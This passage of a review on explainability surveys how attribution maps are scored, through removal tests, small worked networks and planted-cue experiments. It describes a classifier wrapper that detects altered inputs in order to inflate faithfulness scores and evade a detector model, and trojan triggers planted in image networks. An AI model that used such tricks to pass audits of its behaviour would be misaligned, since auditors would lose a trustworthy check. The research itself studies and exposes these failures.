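Other researchers optimize the insertion and deletion areas themselves. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* does this with a method called Ra-NEM, which trains a second network to produce the maps. This masking network reads the classifier's internal signals and returns an attribution for every pixel, while the classifier stays fixed. Each training step works as follows:

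1. The masking network assigns a value to every pixel of a photograph.
2. The program adds random noise to these values, picks a random number k and keeps the k pixels with the highest totals.
3. It fills the other pixels with black, a blur or random noise, choosing between the three at random.
4. The classifier processes the altered photograph. The loss is minus its confidence in the class it predicted for the intact one.
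5. The program adjusts the masking network to reduce the loss.

Because k is random, reducing the average loss amounts to raising the insertion area. But each pixel is either kept or replaced, so a tiny change in its value in the map usually has no effect and the gradient is zero. Ra-NEM therefore alters the photograph with a strict cut-off but computes the gradient as if the cut-off were gradual.

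The paper treats the deletion area as covered by the same objective. This is true of its own deletion curve, which removes the lowest-ranked pixels first and is therefore the insertion curve run backwards. It is not always true of the standard deletion curve. The standard deletion and insertion areas add up to 1 in the linear example above, but they need not when either of two redundant cues is enough for the model.

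On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Ra-NEM's insertion area minus its deletion area averaged 0.494 over four classifiers, compared with 0.422 for RISE, which averages many random masks weighted by the classifier's confidence. Ra-NEM came first on three classifiers, beating the next-best method by 0.03 to 0.05. On VGG-16 it came fifth, with 0.395 against 0.532 for RISE, so optimizing a score doesn't guarantee the best result. The paper suggests this is probably because most of the other methods work on the photograph they are explaining, whereas Ra-NEM predicts a map from what it learned on other photographs.

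The paper also reports two measures that were not part of the training objective. The first is robustness, or how much slight noise in the input changes a map. Ra-NEM averaged 0.152, the lowest of the nine methods. Stability is useful but weak evidence of accuracy, since a fixed map such as Fake-CAM would score a perfect 0. The second is the parameter randomization test. The average correlation between Ra-NEM's maps before and after randomization was 0.051, close to the ideal of zero, though the values for individual classifiers ranged from −0.096 to 0.182.

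The test does not rule out that Ra-NEM's maps rely on a shortcut such as outlining the object, although the paper concludes that they depend on how the classifier works. The masking network takes the classifier's internal signals as input, so scrambling the classifier would scramble the maps whatever the network had learned. A network that had learned to outline objects from those signals would probably pass the test too.

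*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trains an explainer network directly on both standard curves. The loss is the deletion area minus the insertion area, plus a small penalty for isolated peaks. The network receives only the photograph and the class, not the classifier's internal signals. During training, the method divides the photograph into a grid of between 7 × 7 and 28 × 28 cells and averages the attributions in each cell. It then computes how strongly each cell belongs at each rank, rather than assigning it a single rank. Adding up each cell's weights for the first k ranks gives a soft mask, which blends the photograph with a replacement image. The classifier's output therefore changes smoothly with the attributions, which makes the gradient informative. Schinagl and colleagues use a coarse grid partly because an explainer trained on single pixels could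 learn patterns that exploit the classifier's weaknesses.

For a vision transformer on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, the new method's insertion area minus its deletion area was 0.473. The best competing method, which runs the transformer on subsets of the patches, scored 0.496. With three extra training steps on each photograph, the new method scored 0.527.

An explainer can also score well on a classifier other than the one it was trained for. On correctly classified photographs, an explainer trained for one vision transformer scored 0.650 on a second, whose own explainer scored 0.715. Another method, which optimizes a map for each photograph using the second transformer directly, scored only 0.624. Schinagl and colleagues suggest that accurate classifiers rely on similar evidence. If so, a high score is weak evidence that a map describes this classifier rather than a similar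 one.

Another of their experiments shows why the difference matters. They fine-tuned a vision transformer on photographs in which every pair of sunglasses came with a small white circle, after which it recognized all the test photographs of sunglasses that had the circle. The explainer for the original transformer highlighted the usual features and missed the circle, which appeared in the map only after extra training steps on the modified transformer. Without such steps, the explainer does not use the classifier at all, so randomizing the classifier's weights would not change the explainer's map for a given class.

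### Changing the model instead of the map

Researchers often combine the two scores for text by subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness. The output on the intact text then cancels out:

comprehensiveness − sufficiency = f(R alone) − f(x without R)

Both remaining terms are the model's outputs on altered texts, so someone who controls the model can push the combined score towards its maximum of 1 without changing its outputs on ordinary texts.

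In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) raised faithfulness scores by putting a wrapper around an existing classifier. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize it. A detector in the wrapper identifies whether a text is intact, contains only the top-ranked words or lacks them. The wrapper passes intact texts to the original classifier. It returns a confidence of 1 in the predicted class for the top-ranked words alone, and 0 for a text without them. Suppose the classifier is 0.7 confident that a review is positive, and 0.4 confident without the top-ranked words. Comprehensiveness, the difference, is 0.3, but the wrapper raises it to 0.7.

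The table shows the results on movie reviews, with the top 10 percent of words as R.

| Map | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Combined score, original | Combined score, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

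Wrapping the classifier did not change its performance on intact reviews or the maps. Yet random maps of the wrapped classifier scored about twice as high as LIME maps of the original.

A developer who had to reach a certain score to pass an audit might build such a wrapper deliberately, but nobody would build one by accident. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) describes a milder problem that can arise without bad intent. Suppose a model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and the experimenter removes a word by replacing it with a mask symbol. If the symbol never occurred in training, the model's output for it, which every removal score for that model uses, depends largely on the random starting weights and the designer's choices.

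One remedy is to add to the training data a copy of each text with most of its words removed at random, so that the model's response to altered texts reflects something it learned. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. But it has to be done before anyone uses the model, and it does not stop a developer who wants to cheat.

Maps can also be designed to score well when a separate model judges them. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) introduced EVAL-X, a model trained on randomly masked inputs, to detect maps that merely encode the answer, for instance by highlighting a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative". Hsia and colleagues evaded detection by highlighting the words in each review that were most typical, in the training data, of the class the classifier had predicted. These words contained no information about the classifier beyond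 its answer, yet EVAL-X predicted the correct class for 83.7 percent of the reviews from ten such words and for 92.4 percent from 100. The classifier's accuracy on the full reviews was 92.5 percent.

### When optimizing the score is legitimate

There is still a good case for optimizing removal scores. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, ask why anyone who accepts a score as the measure of quality should settle for a map that does not maximize it. They build a ranking one word at a time, keeping the 100 best partial rankings at each step. On movie-review sentences, comprehensiveness minus sufficiency was 0.720 for their maps and 0.649 for LIME, and their search was slightly faster than LIME.

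If the claim is only that deleting certain words makes this classifier's confidence drop sharply, while keeping only those words preserves it, then searching for them is reasonable. Anyone can check the claim by running the classifier again, no matter how someone found the words. Hsia and colleagues also accept that optimizing a benchmark within its rules is not cheating, since benchmarks exist to encourage it. But they require a better score to bring real progress, as lower error rates on ImageNet did in computer vision.

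This defence works for a fixed model and a stated removal procedure, including the replacement value, provided the score measures something worth knowing. Fake-CAM's low average drop is a true result, but it shows only that blanking one corner pixel hardly affects the model's output. The wrapper's scores are also true of the wrapped classifier, but we can't infer from them how it handles an ordinary review.

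The defence fails when people use the optimized score as evidence that the map reflects the model's mechanism. A high score supports that claim only to the extent that a wrong map would probably have scored lower. Searching many maps for the highest score makes it more likely that a wrong one will score high, so the same score is weaker evidence for an optimized map than for one that wasn't optimized.

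Testing a map with a removal procedure it was not optimized for restores some of this evidence, because a map that exploits a quirk of one procedure should do worse under another. On the ConvNeXt network, a version of Ra-NEM trained only with random noise scored 0.465 in a test that used black and blurred pixels, almost the same as the 0.468 of the version trained with all three. The maps of Schinagl and colleagues scored 0.555 on ROAD, which they had not optimized, against 0.543 for the best rival. Zhou and Shah's results were mixed. When words were removed in the order their maps ranked them, the classifier's decision changed after 25.2 percent of the words were gone, against 28.1 percent for LIME. But their attributions matched the effects of removing single words less well than LIME's, with a rank correlation of 0.438 against 0.527.

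Such a test might also expose the wrapper, because its detector learned to recognize only one kind of alteration. If the detector mistook texts altered in a new way for intact ones, the original classifier would process them and the score would fall back towards its original level. A developer who knew about the new procedure in advance could train the detector on it too, so an auditor would have to keep the procedure secret.

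## Small functions worked by hand: the same score for different computations

The wrapped classifier's outputs differed from the original's on altered texts, so a new kind of alteration might expose it. But two models can give the same outputs on every input that a removal test uses and still compute them in different ways. Functions of two inputs can show this, and they are small enough to leave no doubt about how each one computes its output.

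### OR and AND

Let x₁ and x₂ each be 0 or 1. The function OR outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1, and AND outputs 1 only if both are. Both functions output 1 on the input (1, 1). Removing x₁ or x₂ means setting it to 0.

With OR, the output stays at 1 when one input is removed and falls to 0 when both are, so the deletion curve runs 1, 1, 0. The two strips under the curve have average heights of 1 and 0.5, so the deletion area is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. With AND, the output falls to 0 at the first removal, so the curve runs 1, 0, 0 and the area is (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25. Swapping the two inputs changes neither function, so the order of removal doesn't affect the area. Every map of OR, including a random one, therefore scores 0.75, and every map of AND scores 0.25.

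In the table, comprehensiveness and sufficiency use x₁ as the only top-ranked input.

| Score at (1, 1) | Good value | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area | low | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Insertion area | high | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Comprehensiveness | high | 0 | 1 |
| Sufficiency | low | 0 | 1 |

The differences between the scores for AND and OR come from the functions and give no information about the quality of the maps. AND's maps score very well on deletion area and comprehensiveness, and OR's score poorly, but the ranking reverses on insertion area and sufficiency. Subtracting one score from the other doesn't help. Insertion minus deletion is 0 for both functions, and so is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, so two functions that respond to removal in opposite ways get the same result.

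A real classifier may behave like OR on one photograph, where any one of several parts would be enough for its answer, and like AND on another. Comparing each map's score with that of a random order on the same photograph corrects for this difference, because a random order also scores 0.75 on OR.

The maps can hide the difference too. With zero as the reference, SHAP gives (0.5, 0.5) for both functions because it averages over the order in which the inputs are set to 1. In OR, the first input set raises the output by 1 and the second adds nothing, and in AND the reverse is true. The map shows that the inputs matter equally, but not whether the model needs both or only one. The difference appears in the interaction between the inputs, f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0), which is −1 for OR and 1 for AND, but a map with one number per input has no entry for it.

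### Redundant inputs that look useless

In OR, comprehensiveness is 0 although the function uses x₁. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, criticize removal tests because, when two active inputs feed an OR, the tests wrongly treat whichever is removed first as useless. A classifier might still label a film review containing both "wonderful" and "delightful" as positive after either word is deleted. Deleting "wonderful" would then make no difference, even though the classifier had used it.

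Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, call the same problem saturation. Once one input has raised the output to its maximum, the other cannot raise it further. The gradient is also zero there, so Gradient fails along with the removal test. Their method, DeepLIFT, compares each unit's value with its value on a reference input and passes the differences back to the inputs. In their example, a small network that computes OR, DeepLIFT gives each input an attribution of 0.5.

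Redundancy also raises the question of whether a map should mark all the evidence or just enough of it. Suppose we add a third input, x₃, that the function ignores, and the intact input is (1, 1, 1). A map that ranks the inputs x₁, x₂, x₃ puts both relevant inputs first and has a deletion area of 0.5. If the map instead ranks them x₁, x₃, x₂, it still starts with an input that is sufficient by itself, but it places the other relevant input last. The deletion area rises to 0.83, so marking just enough of the evidence gets a much worse score.

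*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) tests attribution methods on datasets built from AND and OR. It concentrates on removing the lowest-ranked inputs first, partly because of redundancy. In the three-input example, this order gives both maps an area of 0.83 (higher is better), because x₁ is removed last in each case. The score no longer penalizes the incomplete map or rewards the complete one, so it cannot show whether a map has found all the evidence.

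### Three networks that compute OR

The following three networks all compute OR when their inputs are 0 or 1. The function relu(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

A = relu(x₁ + x₂) − relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

B = x₁ + relu(x₂ − 2x₁)

C = 1 − relu(1 − x₁ − x₂)

Network A adds up the evidence and subtracts any excess over 1. Network B passes x₁ straight to the output and uses x₂ only when x₂ is more than twice x₁. Network C starts from 1 and subtracts whatever evidence is missing. It has the same form as Shrikumar and colleagues' saturation example.

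| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output at (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output at (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output at (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output at (0.5, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Output at (−1, 0) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient at (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| SHAP at (1, 1), zero as reference | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

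A test that removes inputs by setting them to 0 runs the networks only on the first four inputs in the table, where they agree, so any given map gets the same score on all three. The map (1, 0) has a deletion area of 0.75 and a comprehensiveness of 0 for A, B and C. Yet it describes B well near (1, 1), where the output changes with x₁ but not with x₂, and describes A and C poorly.

Replacing x₁ with 0.5 instead of 0 separates B from the others, because B's output falls to 0.5 while theirs stays at 1. With 0.5 as the replacement value for both inputs, B's deletion area is 0.625 if x₁ is removed first and 0.875 if x₂ is removed first. For A and C, the output never falls, so the area is 1 in either order. The changes in score between replacement values can therefore be informative, even though they are awkward. Each replacement value tests the model on different inputs, so agreement at one value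 does not imply agreement at another.

If the inputs cannot be negative, as with pixel brightness or word counts, no replacement value will distinguish A from C, because both networks output the smaller of x₁ + x₂ and 1 whenever x₁ + x₂ is at least 0. Their gradients also agree there, except at the kinks.

The hidden units of A and C work in opposite ways. A has two, with values 2 and 1 on the input (1, 1) and both 0 on (0, 0). C has one, which is 0 on (1, 1) and 1 on (0, 0), so it responds to missing evidence. This difference matters to anyone editing the network. Setting all the hidden units to 0 on the input (1, 1) drops A's output to 0 and leaves C's at 1. On (0, 0), the same edit leaves A's output at 0 and raises C's to 1.

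Models trained on real data could rely on missing evidence too. Zhou and colleagues describe a set of images in which positive examples have a watermark along the top edge and negative ones have it along the bottom. A model could learn to use only the top edge and output "negative" when that edge is blank. The correct map of a negative image would then mark the blank top edge. But replacing a blank edge with blank background changes nothing, so a removal test would give the correct map no credit.

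### The argument from equal outputs

A removal score depends on the map, the removal procedure and the model's outputs on the tested inputs, so any map must get the same score on two models with equal outputs on those inputs. A score therefore cannot be enough to establish that a network's hidden units respond to the presence of evidence, because Network C would get the same score as Network A, and only A's hidden units respond that way.

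This applies to every score that uses only outputs. Testing more images or removing smaller patches helps only if the new inputs include one on which the models' outputs differ.

The example also contradicts the common assumption that models with the same predictions reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg's corollary to this assumption is that a method is unfaithful if it gives different interpretations of models that make the same decisions. By that standard, a method that correctly described A as detecting evidence and C as detecting its absence would be unfaithful.

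Jacovi and Goldberg consider it unproductive to refute interpretation methods by counterexample. Every interpretation simplifies the model, so someone can always find a case where it goes wrong, and they would rather measure how faithful a method is on particular models and tasks. This is a fair objection to rejecting an attribution method because it fails on one contrived network. It is less effective against the argument from equal outputs, which concerns what people infer from a score. Even a score that measures degrees of faithfulness can't distinguish two computations with the same outputs if it uses only those outputs.

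*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that models with similar behaviour usually have similar mechanisms. It proves that every recurrent network, in which signals can travel in loops, has a counterpart without loops that produces the same outputs with the same probabilities after any chosen delay. An experimenter who only sets the input and reads the output at that delay gets no evidence about which network it is, however many trials they run. In one such pair of four-unit networks, recording a single internal unit took about 17 trials to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network, and recording all four units took about four trials.

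He and colleagues also examined ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small language model, that differed only in their random starting point. On a task of choosing the right name to complete a sentence, the models were 91 to 99 percent accurate. To find the parts responsible, they copied the outputs of attention heads, the components that move information between words, from one sentence to another. In two models, copying one head's output was enough to carry the answer over in more than 90 percent of cases. Four models needed two heads, and three models needed three. In the last model, no pair was enough, and the smallest sufficient set they found had five heads.

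These ten models do not have identical outputs, so a detailed comparison might tell them apart. They are weaker evidence than an exact pair in that respect, but they came out of ordinary training and nobody designed them to differ.

Outputs can still be evidence about mechanism, because people usually know something else about the model. An engineer who knows that a model only adds up weighted inputs can work out every weight from a few outputs. That inference depends on the engineer's knowledge as well as the outputs, and such knowledge is much harder to get for a deep network.

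### Claims that need only outputs

Defenders of attribution maps can reply that the maps were never meant to describe mechanism. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, defines attribution as assigning credit for the output to the inputs, and notes that this definition "does not refer to implementation details". It also requires implementation invariance, which means that an attribution method should return the same map for two networks if their outputs are equal on all possible inputs. From this point of view, giving A and C the same map on non-negative inputs is correct.

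They illustrate the requirement with two networks:

f = relu(relu(x₁) − 1 − relu(x₂))

g = relu(relu(x₁ − 1) − relu(x₂))

The inner parts of f and g differ whenever x₁ is below 1, but the outer relu then turns both outputs into 0, so the networks always give the same output. On the input (3, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference, Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT does not meet the requirement, because its basic rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g. DeepLIFT is therefore sensitive to how a network is built, but a reader cannot tell from its numbers how the two networks differ, so a map does not describe the mechanism just because its method breaks the requirement.

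The reply is convincing for claims about how the output depends on the input. If a hospital wants to know whether a timestamp in the corner of an X-ray affects a model's diagnosis, it can run the model with and without the timestamp and compare the results. The hidden units are irrelevant to that question. The same test can support a claim about many X-rays if it covers a representative set of them.

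"The model uses x₁" can mean that changing x₁ alone would change this output, which is false of OR at (1, 1). It can also mean that changing x₁ would change the output for some value of x₂, which is true of OR because x₁ determines the output when x₂ is 0. Testing only single removals from (1, 1) would not reveal this dependence on x₁.

The reply does not cover untested inputs such as (0.5, 1), where A and B differ. It also does not cover claims about the effect of switching off part of the network, or claims that two models reason alike. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not address how the inputs interact or what logic the network follows.

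### An impossibility theorem for SHAP and Integrated Gradients

Even a claim that is purely about outputs can go beyond what a map supports. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves this for all attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output on the real input and the output on the reference input, or the average output if there are several references. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of simpler models, its map is the sum of their maps. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties, which many people count in their favour.

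The problem appears even in models with a single input x. Suppose the reference is 0 and the real input is 1. One model is p(x) = x. Another, q, rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.75, then falls at a rate of 2, reaching 1 at x = 1. Completeness requires an attribution of 1 − 0 = 1 for both models. But if x increases from 1 to 1.1, the output of p rises to 1.1 and the output of q falls to 0.8. Reading the attribution of 1 as "more of x means a higher output" is therefore a mistake for q, although it is correct for p.

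They would get no warning from a perfect removal score. Setting x to 0 lowers the output by exactly 1 in both models, as the attribution predicts, so the infidelity is 0 for both.

By linearity, the same problem arises in models with many inputs. If a model sums a separate function of each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function, and any of these functions can be like p or like q.

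The general theorem makes three main assumptions. The inputs vary continuously, some of the reference values lie outside the neighbourhood that the question is about, and the class of possible models includes piecewise linear functions such as q. Neural networks easily meet the last condition. Suppose someone sees only a feature's attribution and has to choose between two descriptions of how the model behaves near the real input. Under these assumptions, for any rule they use, there are models on which it does no better than guessing. In the example, the attribution is 1 for both p and q, so a rule that answers "rising" 80 percent of the time for p must do the same for q. It is right 80 percent of the time on p and 20 percent on q, an average of 50 percent.

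So SHAP or Integrated Gradients alone is not guaranteed to show whether a slightly higher value of a feature would raise the output. The gradient can show this for very small changes. At x = 1, it is 1 for p and −2 for q. Completeness ties the attribution to a comparison with a reference that may be far from the input, which helps explain the total difference in output but can hide how the function behaves near the input.

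In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask whether a user can learn more about a model's predictions elsewhere from an explanation at one point than from the prediction there alone. This depends on what the user already knows about the model. If the model could be any differentiable function, its gradient at one point is uninformative, because a tiny ripple around that point could produce any gradient and leave the predictions elsewhere unchanged. The gradient becomes informative if the user also knows that its size is limited and that it cannot change too quickly.

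Günther and colleagues find the same pattern for SHAP on decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions. SHAP is uninformative if the number of questions in a row is unlimited and informative if it has a fixed limit. They suggest supplementing explanations with facts about the model, such as how stable its outputs are. But their standard for "informative" is low, because an explanation only has to rule out some patterns of predictions, which may not be enough to answer a particular question.

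The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues is also narrower than its title might suggest. It is a worst-case result, so it shows that a map can mislead about some models in a rich class, not that it does so for most trained networks. It concerns inferences from the attribution alone, and a user who also knew that the output rises steadily with x could rule out q. It covers only the common version of SHAP, which fills in missing features while ignoring the values of the others. Bilodeau and colleagues leave the conditional version, which uses those values, to later work.

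*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result that does apply to conditional SHAP. If two correlated features have equal effects in the data, any model in which one has the higher attribution has a counterpart with the same loss and the opposite ranking. The ranking therefore reflects which of two equally good models the training happened to produce. If the effects differ, conditional SHAP can separate the two features.

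Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of defining the question exactly and then running the model on inputs that answer it. For p and q, evaluating the model at 1 and 1.1 shows whether the output rises between those two points. Learning how a model behaves throughout a neighbourhood takes many more evaluations. These require little compute for a small model of tabular data, but they could require a lot for a large image classifier whose inputs have thousands of pixels.

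Direct testing also requires people to know what to test for. Zhou and colleagues point out that nobody can anticipate every misleading cue in a dataset, which is why developers look at attribution maps. If a map marks the corner of an X-ray, a developer can find a timestamp there that they had not thought of, then run the model without it to see whether the diagnosis changes. But a developer whose map marks nothing suspicious has no particular test to run, and may not discover a cue that the map missed.

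## Networks whose relevant inputs are known in advance

To find out whether attribution maps miss cues, researchers need a network whose relevant inputs they already know. Some set a network's weights by hand, while others train a network on data with a planted cue and then check that it relies on the cue. Most of these experiments evaluate attribution methods, and very few test the removal scores by checking whether the methods with the best scores are the ones that mark the relevant inputs.

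### Why designed data are not enough

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, show that a network may not use all the evidence its designers meant it to use. They trained a network on two images. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left edge, and the other had a round object in the centre and another near the lower right edge. The network classified both images correctly, even when it received only the objects near the edges. With only the central objects, its accuracy was 50 percent, no better than guessing. A map that left out the central object would have been right, but a test that counted both objects as relevant would have penalized it.

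The problem also arises in less extreme cases than a training set of two images. Akter et al. note that high accuracy on breast scans does not show that a classifier relies mainly on the tumour.

### A network that counts coloured pixels

Zhang and colleagues therefore set the network's weights by hand. Each of their images has four patches of different colours on a dark grey background (RGB 20, 20, 20). The network outputs the colour with the most pixels.

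Its first layers recognize a colour by testing for exact numbers. For whole numbers:

greater(x, i) = relu(relu(x − i) − relu(x − i − 1))

equal(x, N) = relu(greater(x, N − 1) − greater(x, N))

The first function is 1 if x is greater than i, and the second is 1 only if x is exactly N. To detect an orange with the values (255, 127, 0), the network runs three such tests and subtracts 2:

orange(r, g, b) = relu(equal(r, 255) + equal(g, 127) + equal(b, 0) − 2)

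An orange pixel gives 3 − 2 = 1. If any of the three values is wrong, the result is 0. Later layers add up the 1s for each colour, and a softmax function turns the totals into probabilities.

This design determines the correct map, in which pixels of the winning colour count for the answer, pixels of the other three colours count against it, and the background has no effect. Zhang and colleagues score each method's maps against the correct ones using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of a map's attribution that falls on relevant pixels, and recall measures how fully the map covers those pixels. They treat an F1 score of 0.5 as a pass.

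Whether a method passed often depended on its settings. Integrated Gradients and occlusion failed with black as the reference and passed with the true background colour. LIME, which gives each segment of an image a single value, failed with one segmentation method and passed with two others. DeepSHAP, a version of DeepLIFT that approximates Shapley values, found the relevant pixels but often got their signs wrong, so that evidence for the answer looked like evidence against it.

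The correct map does not show how the network counts. Zhang and colleagues built the counting layers in two ways. In one, all the weights are equal, so each layer adds up neighbouring values. In the other, one layer applies irregular weights and the next combines the results so that every pixel still counts once. Both networks give the same outputs and have the same correct map. A method that reproduced this map perfectly would therefore identify the inputs the network uses, but not the internal steps it applies to them.

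### Eight methods ranked by three removal scores

Trained networks can behave strangely on unfamiliar inputs, as the breast MRI section explained. To imitate this, Zhang and colleagues added channels that switch on at any pixel whose colour is neither a target colour nor the background. Random connections carry these signals into the counting layers and distort the totals. The removal tests replaced pixels with black, which triggers these channels even though it looks almost the same as the dark grey background.

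Zhang and colleagues ranked eight methods by F1 score and by three removal scores: the insertion area, the deletion area, and Sensitivity-N. Sensitivity-N is much like the faithfulness correlation but is averaged over different numbers N of removed pixels.

Without the erratic responses, the rank correlation with the F1 ranking rose from 0.02 to 0.42 for insertion, from 0.47 to 0.61 for deletion and from 0.65 to 0.81 for Sensitivity-N. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removal scores are unreliable when the removal creates inputs the network was not built to handle.

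These figures need some caution because the standard formula gives quite different correlations when applied to the ranks that Zhang and colleagues also print for each method.

| Removal score | Erratic responses, reported | Erratic responses, from the ranks | No erratic responses, reported | No erratic responses, from the ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion area | 0.02 | −0.36 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
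| Deletion area | 0.47 | −0.19 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.43 |

Either way, agreement is better without the erratic responses. But the F1 ranking also changed between the two comparisons. According to the captions, the first used only the winning colour's pixels and the second used the pixels of all four colours. The deletion area ranked the eight methods in the same order both times, so its apparent improvement in agreement comes entirely from the new F1 ranking. IBA fell from second place to eighth by F1. It marks only evidence for the answer, so it loses recall when evidence against the answer also counts.

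The experiment also compares only eight methods. Two unrelated rankings of eight items have a correlation beyond ±0.74 about one time in 20, and only one of the six reported correlations is beyond that range. The experiment is good evidence that removal scores can disagree with the known relevant inputs, but it does not show how much of the disagreement comes from unfamiliar inputs.

The disagreement can be large. With the erratic responses, Integrated Gradients ranked first on both insertion and deletion but seventh by F1. Zhang and colleagues describe the method's reference inconsistently. If the reference was black, the method and the test used the same replacement value, which would have improved the method's removal scores.

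### Why agreement stays imperfect

Once the erratic responses are gone, replacing a pixel with black should have the same effect on the output as replacing it with the true background colour, (20, 20, 20), because the colour detectors return 0 for both. Zhang and colleagues present the second network as the one without erratic responses, but they also write that its colour detector keeps the extra channels and remains susceptible to such responses. If the channels were still connected, black pixels would have continued to distort the totals.

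The softmax function gives another reason to expect disagreement. Suppose the winning colour has 300 pixels and its only serious rival has 250. Removing 40 of the winning colour's pixels leaves it 10 ahead, with a probability above 0.9999. Removing 60 leaves it 10 behind, with a probability below 0.0001, so the deletion curve drops almost vertically. A map that ranks 60 of the winning pixels first and misses the other 240 can therefore get nearly the same deletion area as a map that finds all 300, but with much lower recall.

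The two kinds of score also treat signs differently. When the F1 score covers all four colours, it ignores whether a pixel counts for or against the answer. Reversing every sign in a perfect map would leave this F1 score at 1 but produce a very poor deletion order, because the pixels that count against the answer would be deleted first.

Zhang and colleagues found much closer agreement on a simpler network that counts white pixels on a black background and outputs the remainder when the count is divided by 30. The correlations were 0.94 for insertion, 0.98 for deletion and 1.00 for Sensitivity-N. Black is the true background, which removes one source of error. But they had to adapt the scores, because removing 30 white pixels leaves the remainder unchanged. The adapted versions remove one pixel at a time and give credit when the output changes, which happens exactly when the pixel is white.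 This comes close to comparing the maps with the correct answer directly, so the high correlations are not very informative about ordinary removal scores.

### Labels reassigned at random

Zhou and colleagues found a way to know which region of an image a trained network uses. They paired bird species that are easy to confuse and randomly reassigned the labels on each pair's photographs, so that nothing in the original photographs predicted the labels. They then altered only the photographs with the positive label, for example by adding a watermark, blurring the outer part or dimming the centre. Without using the alteration, a network would be right about half the time on average, so a network with very high accuracy had to be using it.

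They trained 100 networks this way, and 70 percent of them reached a test accuracy above 95 percent. They tested Gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP on these networks. A correct map should put almost all its attribution in the region where the alteration could appear, because nothing outside that region could help the network. None of the methods did so consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69 percent of its attribution in regions that covered 40 percent of the image.

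A map of random numbers would have put 40 percent of its attribution inside the region. On these averages, SHAP gave a pixel inside the region about 3.3 times as much attribution as a pixel outside it, so the maps contained information. But almost a third of the attribution fell outside the region, where there was nothing useful, and a developer who did not know about the region could easily have thought those pixels were relevant.

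The results also varied with the type of alteration. The maps often marked the region of a watermark better when the watermark was present than when it was missing, although its absence was just as good a reason for a negative output. The share of attribution in the altered region should have risen with accuracy during training, but it rose clearly only for SHAP with watermarks. SHAP also marked conspicuous watermarks better than faint ones, although people are more likely to need a map to find the faint ones.

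Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on text. They randomly labeled beer reviews as positive or negative, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Only the articles could predict the label, and a classifier trained on these reviews reached over 97 percent accuracy. The articles made up 7.9 percent of the words and received 8.6 percent of the attention weight, hardly more than if attention had been spread evenly across all words.

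The random labels improve on earlier planted-cue tests. In one of these, every dog or bird appeared on a background that matched its class, and the researchers assumed that a correct map would mark only the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on those images was accurate when shown either the background or the animal alone. Their own design rules out this second cue, but it does not show which pixels within the altered region a network uses.

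They recommend testing an attribution method before relying on it, by training a model that has to use a known cue and checking that the method finds that cue. This is sensible, and more direct than choosing the method with the best removal score. A method that fails the test is a poor choice for finding similar cues in the real model, though passing does not guarantee that it will find them.

### Sixteen methods and a planted trigger

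In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted trojans in trained networks, so that each network gave a particular wrong answer whenever a trigger appeared. They pasted a small picture into one of every 3,000 training photographs, changed the label and trained the network a little further. Afterwards, adding a smiley emoji made the network classify 95.8 percent of test photographs as bullfrogs, whatever they showed.

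They then ran 16 attribution methods on 100 photographs with triggers, using two networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-19. They computed each map's pixel-by-pixel correlation with a mask that was 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere, and used an edge detector as the comparison. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Gradient, LIME and three other methods did only slightly better than it on average.

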